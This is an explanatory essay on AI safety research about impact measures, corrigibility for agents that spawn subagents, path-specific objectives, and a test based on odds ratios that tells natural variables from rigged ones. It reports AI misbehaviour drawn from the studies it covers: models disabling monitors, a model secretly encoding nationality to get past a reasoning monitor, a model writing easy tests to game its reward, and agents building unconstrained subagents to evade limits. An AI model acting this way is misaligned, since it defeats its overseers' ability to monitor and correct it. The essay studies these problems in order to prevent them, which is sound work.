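Another reader was less hopeful, and asked who is responsible if a couple's son walks around and breaks a vase. The answer depends on the son's age and much else, so the reader expected that a robust impact measure would need a lot of detail about its surroundings. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments and that responsibility was a "red herring". It may be one for a measure that depends only on the state of the world, but attainable utility preservation measures what one agent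 can do, so it needs some way to decide whether a subagent's power belongs to that agent. The same reader considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing. But the formula can't distinguish people from subagents, and the reader worried that without the comparison the agent would try to keep people from becoming good at the goals in the penalty.

### Guarantees for agents that create agents

Researchers working on corrigibility face the same problem. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues included among their requirements for corrigibility that any agents the AI creates must also be corrigible. Two recent papers claim guarantees of this kind.

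In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) first lets an agent refuse any change to its goal without penalty, so the agent has no reason to put effort into preventing changes in other ways, such as disabling a shutdown button. Hudson then rewards each action according to how well it would have turned out if the agent had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent takes the same actions as before, but now accepts changes because accepting brings slightly more reward.

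To cover new agents, Hudson also lets the agent refuse changes to its descendants and penalizes it for creating agents that aren't corrigible. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them. Hudson proves that the resulting agent is corrigible and has no incentive to create non-corrigible descendants, either directly or through its subagents.

The theorem assumes a known list of the actions that create non-corrigible agents. Hudson doesn't fully define these actions, but suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on a non-corrigible goal. That list would miss an AI that wrote an ordinary program or persuaded a person to act for it. Hudson's experiments don't test the extension, because the task did not involve creating other agents. In those experiments, prompting three language models with the transformed goal reduced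 the average rate at which they disabled a monitor from 73.4% to 1.0%.

Nayebi includes an explicit "spawn" action, which starts a new agent. The main assumption is that every new agent inherits its maker's five ranked goals. The definition of spawning therefore makes the new agent corrigible, and the theorem does not show that an AI would choose to build such an agent. Given this assumption, Nayebi bounds the chance that an assistant will act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step over a fixed number of rounds. The proof covers one assistant's actions and doesn't add up the failures of its descendants. If a thousand descendants each had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%.

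The bound also requires the safety goals to outweigh anything the agent could gain in later rounds. By Nayebi's figures, adjusting the goals' weights can achieve this only if the agent values a reward one round away less than a third as much as a reward now. For agents that care more about the future, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. Discounting the future heavily also makes the bound much looser. If a reward loses 70% of its value with each round of delay, then over ten rounds the bound multiplies the agent's errors by about 73,000, before other factors.

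Nayebi's theorem also covers net benefit to humans, provided that people shut the agent down whenever they should expect its work to do harm, and that shutting it down at the start is not harmful on average. But the formula gives a usable guarantee only if the expected value of the agent's work, even in the worst safe case, equals the greatest value possible in a single round. This means the work must always be as valuable as it could be, and even then the formula allows no error.

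If an agent doesn't inherit its goals in this way, no general method can determine whether it is safe. Nayebi proves this by considering an agent that runs a computer program and causes a catastrophe only if the program finishes. A perfect safety checker could then tell whether any program would ever finish, which is known to be impossible. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, but the agent could behave well for that long and cause harm later.

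One possible solution is to restrict the kinds of agents that anyone may build, although Nayebi doubts that people would accept this. Armstrong's design includes such a restriction: it limits the variables an AI may use to define its robot's goals.

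## Why not make the subagent ignore whether the other AI is on?

Bob's robot is dangerous because it can act differently depending on whether Alice is on. Making the robot ignore this is one of several ideas that failed when Armstrong tested them on a separate thought experiment, although it looks simpler than restricting every variable in the robot's goals.

In the thought experiment, the US president may or may not die of natural causes on 1 April. Programmers have built an AI that will behave well if the president dies, but nobody knows what it will do if the president lives. They want it to behave well in that case too, but they can't simply require this because they can't define "behave well". The president's death is the calibration case, like Alice being off, and the president's survival is the deployment case.

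A reader asked how programmers could make an AI behave well in one case but not in every case. Armstrong pointed to the asteroid scheme, where reduced impact produces good behaviour if Alice is off, without anyone defining good behaviour in general. He made the new example harder by choosing an event that, unlike a scrambled signal, would change things everywhere.

### Trusting the behaviour to carry over

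Without special measures, an AI that behaves well if the president dies might behave badly if the president lives. Suppose the vice president will start a nuclear war on taking office but is otherwise harmless. A well-behaved AI might follow the rule "if the vice president becomes president, launch a coup". If the president dies, an AI with the rule "launch a coup on 2 April" does exactly the same thing. But if the president lives, the first rule has no effect, while the second makes the AI overthrow a government for no reason.

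Nobody can tell which rule the AI follows by watching it in the calibration case. One reader proposed extra code to cancel the coup if the president was alive. Armstrong replied that people can patch a problem they know about, but the coup is only one example and nobody can predict the others. Another reader suggested asking the AI what it would advise if it lived in the world where the president had died. Armstrong answered that such an AI would want to act well in that world and might not know what acting well means in any other.

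### Hiding the fact or falsifying it

Suppose the programmers forbid the AI to use the president's death in its decisions. It can still use news reports of the death, or a combination of events that would almost never happen if the president lived. For example, three otherwise unrelated signs might each be 99 times as likely if the president has died. All three together are then 99³, or about 970,000, times as likely, so an AI that looks for the combination is almost unaffected by the ban.

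Something similar happened in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model to accept or reject simulated loan applications. An applicant's nationality affected how well the loan performed, and a monitor checked the model's working notes for references to nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, the model learned to secretly encode the nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision.

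A stricter rule would stop the death from affecting the AI's decisions by any route. Counterfactual fairness is a similar rule from fairness research, under which a person's race or gender must have no causal effect on a decision. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) describes when an AI can have a reason to respond to a fact. The fact must affect something the AI observes, the observation must help predict how well the AI will do, and the AI's decision must be able to affect its goal. Under the stricter rule, the AI would have to ignore the news, the markets and most conversations, because a president's death affects them all. Bob's robot would have to ignore anything Alice had affected, including the laser.

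The programmers could instead make the AI believe that the president has died, whatever the evidence. The AI would then have to explain why the president keeps appearing in public. It would suspect a conspiracy, and each failure to expose it would make the conspiracy seem larger and more powerful. If someone showed the AI evidence that could not be faked under the laws of physics, it would conclude that those laws were wrong. Behaviour that might be good in a world of invisible conspiracies could be very dangerous in the real world.

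Armstrong later noticed that a false belief might also stop working. In *JFK was not assassinated*, he imagines an agent that is certain nobody assassinated President Kennedy. At first it dismisses the films as fakes and the body as a double's. But as its investigations fail, it comes to expect that new evidence will also support the official story, because it thinks the conspirators were so thorough. Eventually it may decide that the gunman missed and that Kennedy died at the same moment from an unrelated cause.

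Suppose the agent initially thinks a conspiracy is a million times likelier than this coincidence, but gives the conspirators only a 90% chance of faking each new piece of evidence. The coincidence would make every piece certain, so after about 130 pieces it becomes the likelier explanation. The agent then expects almost the same future as everyone else, so its false belief has little effect on what it does. Changing the AI's utilities instead of its beliefs avoids both problems, but that is the kind of indifference that let Bob build a dangerous robot.

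The AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey suggested letting the AI update its models of the world normally, then having a program change "the president lives" to "the president died" in every model before each prediction. This small change to the data can make the models describe a completely different world. If the vice president is certain to start a nuclear war after taking over, the AI will gather information from a peaceful world but act as if it were in a wasteland.

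Armstrong imagines this AI in Paris, which the war would have reduced to a crater. An AI with a fixed false belief would think that somebody had hidden the crater behind fake buildings. Dewey's AI would see an intact army barracks and start digging for its remains under imaginary rubble. At a flower show, it might hear that roses grow badly in southern Quebec and write to a non-existent "Third God-Emperor of America" about the region's farm statistics. A single fact can't be changed sensibly without deciding what else changes with it.

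### Restricting decisions, then values

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. In this example, an arrow might run from the president's death to "warmonger in office", and another from there to "nuclear war". The programmers could let the AI's decisions depend on the death only through these later events. The AI would have no false beliefs, and it would respond to a war the same way whether the president had lived or died.

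But the first AI could decide to build a second AI that finds out whether the president is alive and acts differently depending on the answer. The first AI can make this decision without using any forbidden facts, and the second AI is free to use them. Bob's robot avoids the limits on Bob in the same way.

Restricting what the AI values seems better, because its values also cover the effects of anything it builds. If its utility depends only on later events such as nuclear war, a second AI that starts a war will lower that utility whether the president lives or dies. This would work if all the permitted variables had sensible meanings, but the rule doesn't guarantee that they do.

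Consider a variable W that is true if there is nuclear war and the president has died, or if there is peace and the president has lived. W is a rigged variable, because its meaning switches with the very fact that the programmers wanted to exclude. Suppose the AI loses one unit of utility whenever W is true:

| President | World | W | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | War | True | −1 |
| Dies | Peace | False | 0 |
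| Lives | War | False | 0 |
| Lives | Peace | True | −1 |

The AI tries to keep the peace if the president dies, as its programmers want, but does better by starting a war if the president lives. This follows the rule because its utility function contains only W. Bob could do the same to its robot by rewarding it for "peace if Alice is off, nuclear war if Alice is on".

Still, this restriction comes closer to working than the others. The AI can know all the facts, and its values cover whatever its subagents do. But it lacks a way to keep rigged variables off the permitted list. Armstrong connected this problem with a philosophical puzzle about an invented colour called grue.

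### Is the problem well defined?

One reader thought the problem was ill-posed. The programmers have to change the AI somehow to make good behaviour carry over, and the reader asked which changes would count. Armstrong thought people could find a suitable change without knowing what good behaviour was. The reader replied that they might, but they couldn't know they had succeeded. The reader added that even people who knew what good behaviour was would still have to say what counts as an extension of it.

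The objection is too strong if it means that nobody could make progress. People can recognise some failures, such as a pointless coup, without a definition. They can also test a method on simple problems where they do have a definition, by hiding the definition from the AI and checking whether its behaviour carries over.

But the reader was right that "carry over" can have more than one reasonable meaning. An AI's goal might be "remove any warmonger who takes power" or "keep warmongers away from power". Either goal could lead to a coup if the president dies. If the president lives, an AI with the first goal does nothing, while an AI with the second might remove a warmongering vice president who would take over if the president died later. Neither goal uses a rigged variable, and choosing between them requires a judgement about what is good. A ban on rigged variables can therefore rule out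 some bad ways of carrying the behaviour over, but it can't identify the right one.

### Removing a reason to influence something

Later researchers tried to remove an AI's reason to influence some chosen part of the world without making the AI ignorant of it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) gives one motivation for this, arguing that an AI with a settled goal has a reason to make people less likely to overrule it, even if the goal is human welfare, because it can often do so without harming anyone.

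Carey and colleagues study such reasons with a causal influence diagram, which shows an agent's decision, its utility and the variables that connect them. The agent can have a control incentive over a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. For example, a lecturer who wants good test results may have an incentive to control attendance by keeping lectures offline. The lecturer has no incentive to control student illness, because where the lectures are held doesn't affect it.

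Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cut the unwanted chain when they calculate the agent's score. They call a part of the world delicate if it's hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as with a person's political beliefs. Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. Apart from a constant, the agent's score for a is

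U(a, Z_ā)

Here Z_ā is the value Z would have had if the agent had taken the default action. The agent gets credit for every effect of its action except those that work by changing Z.

In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's simplest experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Their method treats the person's position as delicate and calculates each score as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent notices and takes the short path.

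The second experiment simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy. However, the simulation assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

An agent with no reason to change something can therefore still change it. The method makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects on the delicate part of the world are unlikely to be bad, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They think stability may be reasonable to assume for some isolated systems but is hard to prove. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) distinguishes an incentive to control something from an "impact incentive", which includes influence that is only a side effect.

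The method improves on two earlier proposals. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016) scores an action as if the agent's usual behaviour had determined the state of a chosen channel, such as a shutdown button. A reader noticed that the agent might then ignore useful warnings. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press the button, and the agent should make a paperclip if the button will be pressed and a staple if it won't. If a correct paperclip is worth slightly more than a correct staple, the agent makes a paperclip even after seeing from the toss that the button won't be pressed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method can avoid this by forecasting the delicate part of the world from the current situation, including the coin.

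Armstrong's own version, in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, gives the button a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the AI's action. Three years later, a reader found that the AI could exploit this by entering a lottery and arranging for someone to press the button if it loses. If the fixed probability of an unpressed button is 50%, the AI calculates at least a 50% chance of winning, because an unpressed button would mean it had won. Path-specific objectives avoid this mistake by setting the delicate variable directly in the model, instead of treating its value as evidence about the lottery.

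### When the altered world never occurs

Setting the variable directly creates another difficulty, similar to the one with Dewey's proposal. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes it in criticizing an earlier design by Carey and colleagues. That design recommends posts by predicting what a user would have clicked if the posts hadn't changed the user's opinions.

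Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game in which an AI picks a new player's first opponent in order to sell weapons. A longsword and a more expensive mace are equally good, and the player knows this at first. If the player loses to an opponent with the mace, the player overrates the mace and buys one. To remove the AI's incentive to mislead the player, the designers make the AI predict purchases as if the player still rated the weapons equally. But the match also teaches the player how to use whichever weapon the opponent has.

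| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's rating | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Equal | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Equal | Unknown |

The AI needs a prediction for the last row, but that combination never occurs in its data. The first two rows fit the theory that players buy the weapon they rate higher, or the cheaper one if they rate both equally. They fit equally well with the theory that players buy the weapon they can use. If the AI adopts the second theory, it will still expect to sell the mace and choose the opponent who carries it.

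If a few players do fit the last row, they may be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI might then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist would buy. The designers could also exclude the effect of the player's skill, but a reader pointed out that each exclusion makes the AI worse at selling anything. After enough exclusions, choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

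The developers of the criticised design accepted that removing an AI's incentive to control something doesn't stop the AI from influencing it as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because the AI can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

### Does this solve the president problem?

With path-specific objectives, Bob's designers could treat Alice's state as delicate. Bob would then gain nothing by switching Alice off, so the asteroid scheme would not need the compensating constant.

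But path-specific objectives only remove an AI's reason to bring about a fact, while the president problem is about how the AI responds to one. The ice cream agent won't push the person into the river, but it changes its plan if it finds the person there. Similarly, an agent with no reason to affect the president's health could still act differently depending on whether the president lives or dies.

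Subagents are still a problem. If the ice cream agent builds a robot to fetch the ice cream, the agent is neither rewarded nor penalised when the robot pushes someone into the river, so, like Bob, it has no reason to make the robot careful. Building robots would fail the stability condition, because the agent could cause serious harm without having any reason to.

A newer method also limits an agent's reasons to act, but it restricts how far ahead the agent optimises instead of which variables its utility function includes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues train an agent to maximise only the immediate reward for each step, together with an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the step leads to. The researchers prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to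 mislead the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were very easy to pass. With the new method, the model got lower measured rewards but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests. The researchers think current risks are limited and don't recommend the method for today's systems, because it could keep those systems from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

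This gives some protection against a dangerous subagent. An AI trained this way would be rewarded only for what the overseer expected of its robot when the AI built it, not for what the robot did later. The overseer could also judge how the robot would behave in the real case, in which Alice is on. But if a careful robot and a dangerous one looked equally good to the overseer, the training would give the AI no reason to prefer the careful one. The method therefore depends on the overseer understanding the robot, whereas Armstrong wanted to restrict its goals in advance.

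Path-specific objectives, like Armstrong's restriction, depend on a good choice of variables. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt admit that in real settings it is unclear how to "carve up reality" into the parts of a diagram. A rigged variable could also defeat their method. For example, if the variable that the designers marked as delicate meant the person's position on weekdays and the weather at weekends, the ice cream agent would leave the person alone from Monday to Friday but would again have a reason to push them into the river on Saturday.

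## How can a natural variable be told from a rigged one?

The rigged variable W from the president example was true if the president died and there was war, or if the president lived and there was peace. It has the same structure as "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented to show a problem with learning from experience. An object is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

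Armstrong changed the definition slightly. Let X be any fact that can be true at some times and false at others, such as "it is daytime". An object is grue if it is green when X is true and blue when X is false, and bleen if the colours are reversed. A permanently grue object would change colour whenever X changed, and on Earth somebody would have to build one, perhaps from a screen and a timer. But any green or blue object is either "currently grue" or "currently bleen". A leaf that stays green is currently grue by day and currently bleen by night.

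If X is the president's death, and war and peace replace green and blue, then W means "currently grue". The programmers want to let the AI's goals refer to war but not to W, so they need a test to tell them apart.

### Why the definition doesn't settle it

Rejecting every variable whose definition joins two unrelated conditions with an "or" would not reliably separate natural variables from rigged ones, because green can be defined in the same way as grue. An object is green if it is grue when X is true and bleen when X is false. To somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" would have the suspicious definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a similar test from Rudolf Carnap's reply to Goodman, which would exclude words whose definitions mention a particular time or place.

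Likewise, there is a war if W is true and the president died, or if W is false and the president lived. An AI that stored W as a basic variable could describe W with a single symbol but would need a longer expression for war.

Goodman's own answer was that people should prefer the words they have used most often in past predictions, which he called entrenched. Entrenchment explains why people expect green emeralds, but it helps less with an AI, which may describe the world in variables that nobody has used before. A sensible new variable and a rigged one would then have no history of use to tell them apart.

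Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the two pairs of words are perfectly symmetrical only if one considers just their definitions. In ordinary circumstances, other facts distinguish them. Gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including colour, but no such regularity holds for grue.

Somebody could try to restore the symmetry by translating all of science into grue-like terms. Norton compares this to supposing that everything doubled in size overnight, while every process slowed to half speed and every mass halved. Leaving gravity aside, no experiment could detect the change. In the new description, emeralds would have gone from green to infrared, but every instrument for measuring colour would have changed with them. Norton concludes that the old and new descriptions are most likely two ways of stating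 the same facts, so nobody needs a reason to choose between them.

### Naturalness depends on the evidence

Armstrong also looked beyond the definitions to how people learn about each variable. On Earth, people can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and can learn the time from a clock without seeing the object. Looking at an emerald outdoors teaches them something about both. But they almost never learn that an object is currently grue without learning its colour and the time. Learning more about the time can also reverse their opinion about whether an object is currently grue, even if they have learned nothing new about the object. The philosopher Richard Swinburne similarly pointed out that someone can show that an object is green without showing what the date is.

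The evidence could be different in another world. Armstrong imagines a planet, Chiron Beta Prime, with one large blue sun and several small green ones. The green suns are always visible, while the blue sun rises and sets. Let X be true when the blue sun is down. Emeralds always look green and sapphires always look blue, but diamonds look green when the blue sun is down and blue when it is up. Diamonds are therefore grue, and the inhabitants have an ordinary word for this. They can identify a grue stone in the dark by testing its hardness, without knowing its apparent colour or the time.

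Bleen seems absurd to them because nothing on their planet is bleen unless somebody makes it so. On a second planet, with a large green sun and several small blue ones, bleen is an everyday word and grue is not.

These people live under the same physics as people on Earth. The first planet's inhabitants use "grue" for roughly what people on Earth call white, a tendency to reflect both blue and green light. One reader pointed out that turquoise would be grue too, and that somebody with a red torch could tell turquoise from diamond. Armstrong agreed that their grue would cover a collection of Earth colours, including white. A new instrument such as the torch can therefore change which categories are convenient, even on the same planet.

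His other example is energy. A philosopher proposes adding together the inverse of an object's distance from the centre of the Earth, the square of its speed, its temperature, and some complicated terms for its mass, shape and composition, each with its own weight. With the right weights, this sum is energy, one of the most useful quantities in physics, even though it looks far more artificial than grue. Replacing the inverse of the distance with the inverse of its cube would make the sum useless, at least in a world with three dimensions of space. Nobody could tell which of the two formulas is useful by how tidy they look.

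The AI's designers already know which fact X worries them, such as the president's death or the other AI being on. They only need to know whether a variable is natural given X and the evidence they expect to find, so they don't have to say which variables are natural in general.

### From evidence to a formula

Armstrong turned this into a number. The asteroid scheme provides a convenient example. Let X be the event that Alice is on and Z the event that the laser hits the asteroid. There are four possible combinations, and the following probabilities are invented:

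| | Laser hits (Z) | Laser misses (¬Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice on (X) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Alice off (¬X) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Now somebody reads a meter on Alice's power supply, and the reading is three times as likely if Alice is on. The reading has nothing to do with the laser except through Alice. To update the table, multiply both numbers in the top row by 3, then divide all four by their new total, which is 2:

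| | Laser hits (Z) | Laser misses (¬Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice on (X) | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Alice off (¬X) | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The chance that Alice is on has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of a hit has risen from 0.5 to 0.65, because a hit is more likely when Alice is on. But the product of the top left and bottom right numbers, divided by the product of the other two, has not changed. It was 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 16 before the reading, and it is 0.6 × 0.2 / (0.15 × 0.05) = 16 after it.

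Evidence about the laser alone doesn't change this ratio either. If an observatory's report is twice as likely after a hit, both numbers in the left column double. One is in the numerator and the other is in the denominator, so the doubling cancels out.

A stranger kind of evidence, which bears on whether X and Z match but not on either one separately, does change the ratio. Suppose a note reads "either Alice is on and the laser hit, or Alice is off and it missed". If the note is three times as likely when this is true as when it is false, it triples the top left and bottom right numbers, and the ratio goes from 16 to 144.

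To show that nothing has been left out, Armstrong uses the logarithms of the four probabilities, so that multiplying a probability becomes adding to its logarithm. Adding the same amount to all four logarithms makes no difference, because the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1 anyway. That leaves three independent ways for evidence to change the table:

| Evidence about | X, Z | X, ¬Z | ¬X, Z | ¬X, ¬Z |
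|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | + | + | − | − |
| Z alone | + | − | + | − |
| Whether X and Z match | + | − | − | + |

Any possible change is a mixture of these patterns. A natural Z allows the first two, separately or together, but not the third. Four logarithms, less one for the rescaling and two for the permitted patterns, leave a single quantity that has to stay fixed. To write it down, let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of the four combinations after a piece of evidence e, in the order of the table's columns. The quantity is then

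L(e) = log[ad / (bc)]

The first two patterns add nothing to L, while each unit of the third adds four.

Statisticians call the fraction inside the logarithm the odds ratio, because it is the odds of Z given X divided by the odds of Z given ¬X. In the first table those odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so their ratio is 16. According to *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024), George Udny Yule was already discussing in 1912 how the ratio stays the same when the rows and columns of a table are multiplied by constants.

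Lin (2026) proves the converse in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*. If two tables have the same odds ratio and no zeros, reweighting the rows and columns of one can turn it into the other. So if L stays the same, the evidence had the permitted form and carried no information about matching.

Armstrong's naturalness measure is the variance of L(e) over all the evidence people expect to find. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is zero only if L has the same value whatever the evidence is. A higher number means a less natural variable, so the name is a little misleading.

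### Natural does not mean independent

A variable can be natural given X and still depend heavily on X. In the first table, a hit is four times as likely when Alice is on as when it is off. As long as each piece of evidence is about only Alice or only the laser, L stays at log 16 and the hit's naturalness measure is zero.

The reverse can happen too. Let V be true if the laser hits with Alice on or misses with Alice off. The first table gives V a probability of 0.8 whether Alice is on or off, so V is independent of X. Its odds ratio is 1. But the observatory's report, which doubles the probability of a hit relative to a miss, changes the ratio to 4:

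| | X, V | X, ¬V | ¬X, V | ¬X, ¬V | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| After the report, before rescaling | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |

An ordinary report about the laser has made V depend on Alice. A test for independence before the report would have wrongly passed V and wrongly rejected the hit. The design therefore needs a separate limit on how much a permitted variable may depend on the other AI.

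Correlation would not work in place of the odds ratio. In the first example, the correlation between Alice being on and a hit was 0.6 before anyone read the power meter and about 0.54 afterwards. A measure based on the variance of the correlation would count this harmless reading against the hit.

Geenens (2023), in *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence*, looks for a number that, together with the separate probabilities of X and Z, fully describes a two-by-two table, and that can vary freely whatever those probabilities are. Earlier results he cites show that any such number must be a one-to-one function of the odds ratio. The logarithm is one such function, and some others always lie between −1 and 1. They would all give zero to the same variables but would score the rest differently. So the mathematics supports Armstrong's definition of a perfectly natural variable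 more strongly than it supports his way of grading imperfect ones.

Swapping X and ¬X, or Z and ¬Z, inverts the odds ratio. Because L is the logarithm of that ratio, this changes the sign of L but not its variance. Green therefore gets the same score as blue, and grue the same as bleen. It also doesn't matter whether the designers define X as Alice being on or off.

### Scoring green and grue

The calculation for the original colours again uses invented numbers. An object is either green or blue, X is either true or false, and all four combinations start out equally likely. The only evidence is one reading from a colour sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether or not X is true.

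If the sensor reads green, the two green combinations have a probability of 0.45 each and the two blue ones have 0.05 each. For the variable "green", the odds ratio is 0.45 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.45) = 1, and its logarithm is 0. A blue reading also gives 0, so L never changes and "green" scores 0.

For "currently grue", the same four probabilities go into different places:

| Sensor reading | X, grue | X, not grue | ¬X, grue | ¬X, not grue | L for grue |
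|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | log 81 ≈ 4.39 |
| Blue | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −log 81 ≈ −4.39 |

The two readings are equally likely, so the mean of L is 0 and its variance is 4.39², or about 19.3. The sensor gives no information about whether the object is currently grue until somebody also knows X, and the score reflects this.

On Chiron Beta Prime, the results are reversed. A hardness test replaces the sensor, and it detects grue stones correctly 90% of the time, whether the blue sun is up or down. Grue now scores 0 and "currently green" scores 19.3, although the definitions are the same and only the kind of evidence available has changed.

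This also answers the objection about basic words. Although green and grue are defined symmetrically, they differ in what the sensor can detect. People who spoke only of grue and bleen could give the sensor's two readings other names, but they would assign the same probabilities to the same events. They would therefore get the same results as English speakers, 0 for green and 19.3 for grue.

A score depends on both the type and the amount of evidence people expect. If half of the readings come from a fairly reliable clock and the other half from the colour sensor, grue's score falls to about 9.7. A clock reading is evidence about X alone, so it leaves L at 0 half of the time. If people instead take two colour readings of every object, grue's score rises to about 63, because two readings that agree change L by twice as much as one. Grue therefore has no single score, and designers could only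 compare scores calculated for the same body of evidence.

### How low is low enough?

Real variables will almost never score exactly zero because, as Armstrong notes, somebody will always write a sentence such as "either the object is green and the sun hasn't set, or neither of these is true". Anyone who gives that sentence any credence gains evidence about whether the two conditions match.

The effect can be very small. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 pieces of evidence are colour readings, and the other is a report on whether an object is currently grue, from a witness who is right 90% of the time. Green's score rises from 0 to about 0.019, while grue's stays at about 19.3. A limit anywhere between these two scores would separate green from grue.

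But Armstrong found no principled way to choose the limit. He suggested catching blends of a natural variable and an unnatural one by comparing a variable with the ones it might be built from, though he wasn't sure his definition would catch them.

A limit on the variance may also fail for rare events, which are often the ones people most want to prevent. Take W again, but suppose that, whether or not X is true, war has a probability of one in a million and a monitor is wrong once in a million readings. L is then twice the logarithm of the odds of war, which is about −55 if the monitor reports peace and about 0 if it reports war.

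That is an enormous difference, but the monitor reports war only about twice in a million readings, so the variance is about 55² × 0.000002, or 0.006. This is a better score than green gets with the occasional odd witness, so any limit that allowed green would also allow the rigged variable.

Designers could use the largest possible change in L instead of its variance. That would expose the rigged variable, but then one cryptic sentence could count as heavily against green as a thousand. They could also calculate the scores as if war and peace were equally likely, which would make the rigged variable's variance very large again. But they would have to know which rare events to treat this way, and the test was supposed to work without such a list.

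### More than two values

Many useful variables have more than two possible values, so they could be rigged in more complicated ways. If an object can be green, blue or red, for instance, a rigged version of its colour could swap only blue and red when X is false.

If Z has n values, there are 2n combinations with X and ¬X, and so 2n logarithms. Rescaling removes one, as before. Evidence about X accounts for one permitted change, and evidence about Z accounts for n − 1. This leaves 2n − 1 − 1 − (n − 1) = n − 1 quantities that have to stay fixed. With two values that is the single L from before. With three colours there are two:

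- log[P(X, green|e) P(¬X, blue|e) / (P(X, blue|e) P(¬X, green|e))]
- log[P(X, blue|e) P(¬X, red|e) / (P(X, red|e) P(¬X, blue|e))]

A separate quantity for green and red is unnecessary because it would equal the sum of these two. If blue and red are swapped when X is false, a colour sensor will make at least one of the two quantities vary.

The statistical literature gives the same count. According to *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019), a table with R rows and S columns needs (R − 1)(S − 1) odds ratios to describe the dependence between its rows and columns. With two rows and n columns, this is n − 1. *Identifying treatment effects on categorical outcomes in IV models* (2025) adds that, if all the probabilities are positive, two tables with the same odds ratios differ only by a reweighting of rows and columns. This result justifies using the odds ratios as a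 test. The formula also covers an X with more than two values. For example, if Alice could be on, off or sending a scrambled signal, a variable with three colours would have four odds ratios to keep fixed.

Each quantity has its own variance, and Armstrong suggests using the largest as the overall score. It seems best to include every pair of values, not just neighbours in the list. Suppose the two quantities above always rise and fall together, each between −4.39 and 4.39, with both ends equally likely. Each has a variance of 19.3, but the quantity for green and red has a variance of about 77. If only neighbours counted, listing the colours in a different order would change the score. Armstrong also thought that comparing variables with different numbers of values might require dividing by the number of values, or a more complicated formula.

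### Probabilities of zero

Armstrong leaves out cases where some combination has a probability of zero, since zero has no logarithm. This excludes the most natural variable in the example, "green", if the colour sensor is perfect. A green reading then gives both blue combinations a probability of zero, so the odds ratio for "green" is zero divided by zero and the variable has no score. A perfect clock would cause the same problem for every variable, because it would rule out either X or ¬X.

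When the zeros come from perfect instruments, designers can treat those instruments as the limit of very good ones. A sensor that is right 99% of the time gives green a score of 0 and grue a score of about 84. At 99.9% accuracy, the scores are 0 and about 191. As the sensor improves, green's score stays at 0 and grue's increases without limit, so the comparison is still clear.

Other zeros come from the meaning of the variable. If Alice is off, the event "Alice sends a coordinate" cannot happen, and the quality of the instrument makes no difference. Statisticians call this a structural zero, and Geenens has to treat tables that contain one separately. Armstrong's measure does not help with such a variable. In the asteroid scheme this may do little harm, because a variable that can be true only when Alice is on depends on Alice as much as any variable could, and the separate limit on dependence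 should exclude it.

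## Does the naturalness test pick the right variables?

In the example where "green" scored 0 and "currently grue" scored 19.3, the colour sensor worked equally well whether X was true or false. Much ordinary evidence works well in only one of those cases, and Armstrong's measure gives worse results with such evidence.

### When the test works

A little algebra shows what the measure depends on. After some evidence e, let a be the log odds of Z if X is true, which is the logarithm of P(Z|X, e) / P(¬Z|X, e). Let b be the log odds of Z if X is false. L(e) is then just a − b, so Z's score is

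Var(a − b)

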